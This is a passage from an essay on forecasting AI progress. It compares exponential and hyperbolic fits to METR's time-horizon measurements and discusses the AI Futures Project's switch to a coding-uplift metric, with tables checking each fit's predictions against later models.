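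In its next update, the team found that events were moving at roughly 70–90% of the speed in AI 2027, depending on which measures it used and how it combined them. That is a good result for such a detailed scenario, but it covers things like revenue and coding ability, and it is little evidence of shrinking doubling times because a steady exponential could also have kept that pace.

In the same update, the AI Futures Project reduced its reliance on time horizons. It said that nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and that people strongly disagree about how hyper-exponential the trend should be. It now prefers to measure "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. In the simple version, the uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's central estimates are a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months,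 and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The uplift minus 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

The full version still accelerates somewhat, but the team thinks the exact shape matters much less for uplift than for time horizons. Forecasts based on time horizons, uplift and revenue gave similar dates, which the team found encouraging. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the parameters for all three, and the team says it may have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views.

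### A hyperbola fitted to METR's horizons

In August 2025, soon after GPT-5 came out, the LessWrong user Valentin2026 fitted this formula to METR's 50% horizons:

H = C / (t_s − t)^q

Here t_s is the end date, C sets the scale, and q controls how abruptly the curve rises. Population had followed this formula with q close to 1. For METR's data, the end date was 6 November 2025 with q = 1, 6 May 2026 with q = 2, and 15 November 2026 with q = 3. Valentin2026 notes that the last date is within two days of von Foerster's.

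The dates are evenly spaced because the time left before a hyperbola reaches infinity is q divided by its current growth rate. That rate was about 1.84 per year, so each extra unit of q delays the date by about six and a half months. As q increases, the curve gets closer to an ordinary exponential.

In the original post, the fit kept improving until q reached 40, which would put the end date around 2046. A nearly exponential curve therefore fit the data best. Valentin2026 set that result aside, partly because the corresponding exponents in physics are usually around 1, and partly because of a view attributed to Jurkovic, that an AI able to do month-long tasks should be close to doing any task. Jurkovic replied that this was not the intended meaning.

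The apparent advantage over the exponential came from a mistake. Valentin2026 had fitted the hyperbola to the horizons themselves but the exponential to their logarithms, and then compared the errors in hours. gjm (2025), in *Hyperbolic model fits METR capabilities estimate worse than exponential model*, fitted both to the horizons themselves. The exponential's total squared error was 0.107, about half the 0.209 of the hyperbola with q = 2. The exponential also won when gjm fitted both to the logarithms. Valentin2026 agreed and corrected the post. (The failed sigmoid forecast by Ge and colleagues involved a similar mismatch, with the opposite conclusion.)

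Later AI models provide a test that neither of them could run at the time. The table extends gjm's exponential and the three hyperbolas. It raises every forecast in the last two rows by 55%, which is how much METR's new tasks lengthened GPT-5's horizon.

| AI model | Measured 50% horizon | Exponential | q = 3 | q = 2 | q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 4.8 h | 3.9 h | 5.0 h | 6.4 h | past its end |
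| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12 h | 9 h | 16 h | 32 h | past its end |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | at least 16 h | 12 h | 32 h | 310 h | past its end |

The sharpest hyperbola stopped fitting the measurements within three months. The one with q = 2 fit until Mythos Preview, whose 95% interval ended at 55 hours. The exponential and the hyperbola with q = 3 both stayed within the measurement error throughout. The measurement of Opus 4.5 was too uncertain to separate these three curves, since METR's note on its limitations leaves open whether the true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

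Refitting after each new AI model doesn't make the predicted end date reliable either. If q is fixed, H^(−1/q) falls linearly to zero, so two measurements are enough to estimate the end date. This table shows the estimates from lines drawn between GPT-4 (4 minutes, March 2023) and each later model on METR's enlarged task set, along with the doubling time of an exponential through the same two points.

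| Latest AI model | End date, q = 1 | End date, q = 2 | End date, q = 3 | Exponential doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 | 5.0 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | March 2026 | September 2026 | 5.1 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | April 2026 | September 2026 | 4.6 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | June 2026 | November 2026 | 4.7 months |

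With q = 1, the hyperbola's end date is always at most a few weeks after the latest AI model. With q = 3, it moves nearly five months later as the data advance by eight months. The exponential's doubling time changes by only about 10%. A fit to two points is crude, but if a hyperbola described the process well, its end date should stabilize as the measurements approach it.

The original end date for q = 3, 15 November 2026, has also passed, and horizons are clearly not infinite. In October, OpenAI's agents still failed at most of its researchers' four-to-eight-hour tasks. Those tasks are messier than METR's, but failing at most of them is still very far from an infinite horizon. Someone who still prefers a hyperbola can raise q to 4 or 5, which moves the end date in Valentin2026's fits to May or December 2027. METR's measurements up to Mythos Preview can't rule out either.
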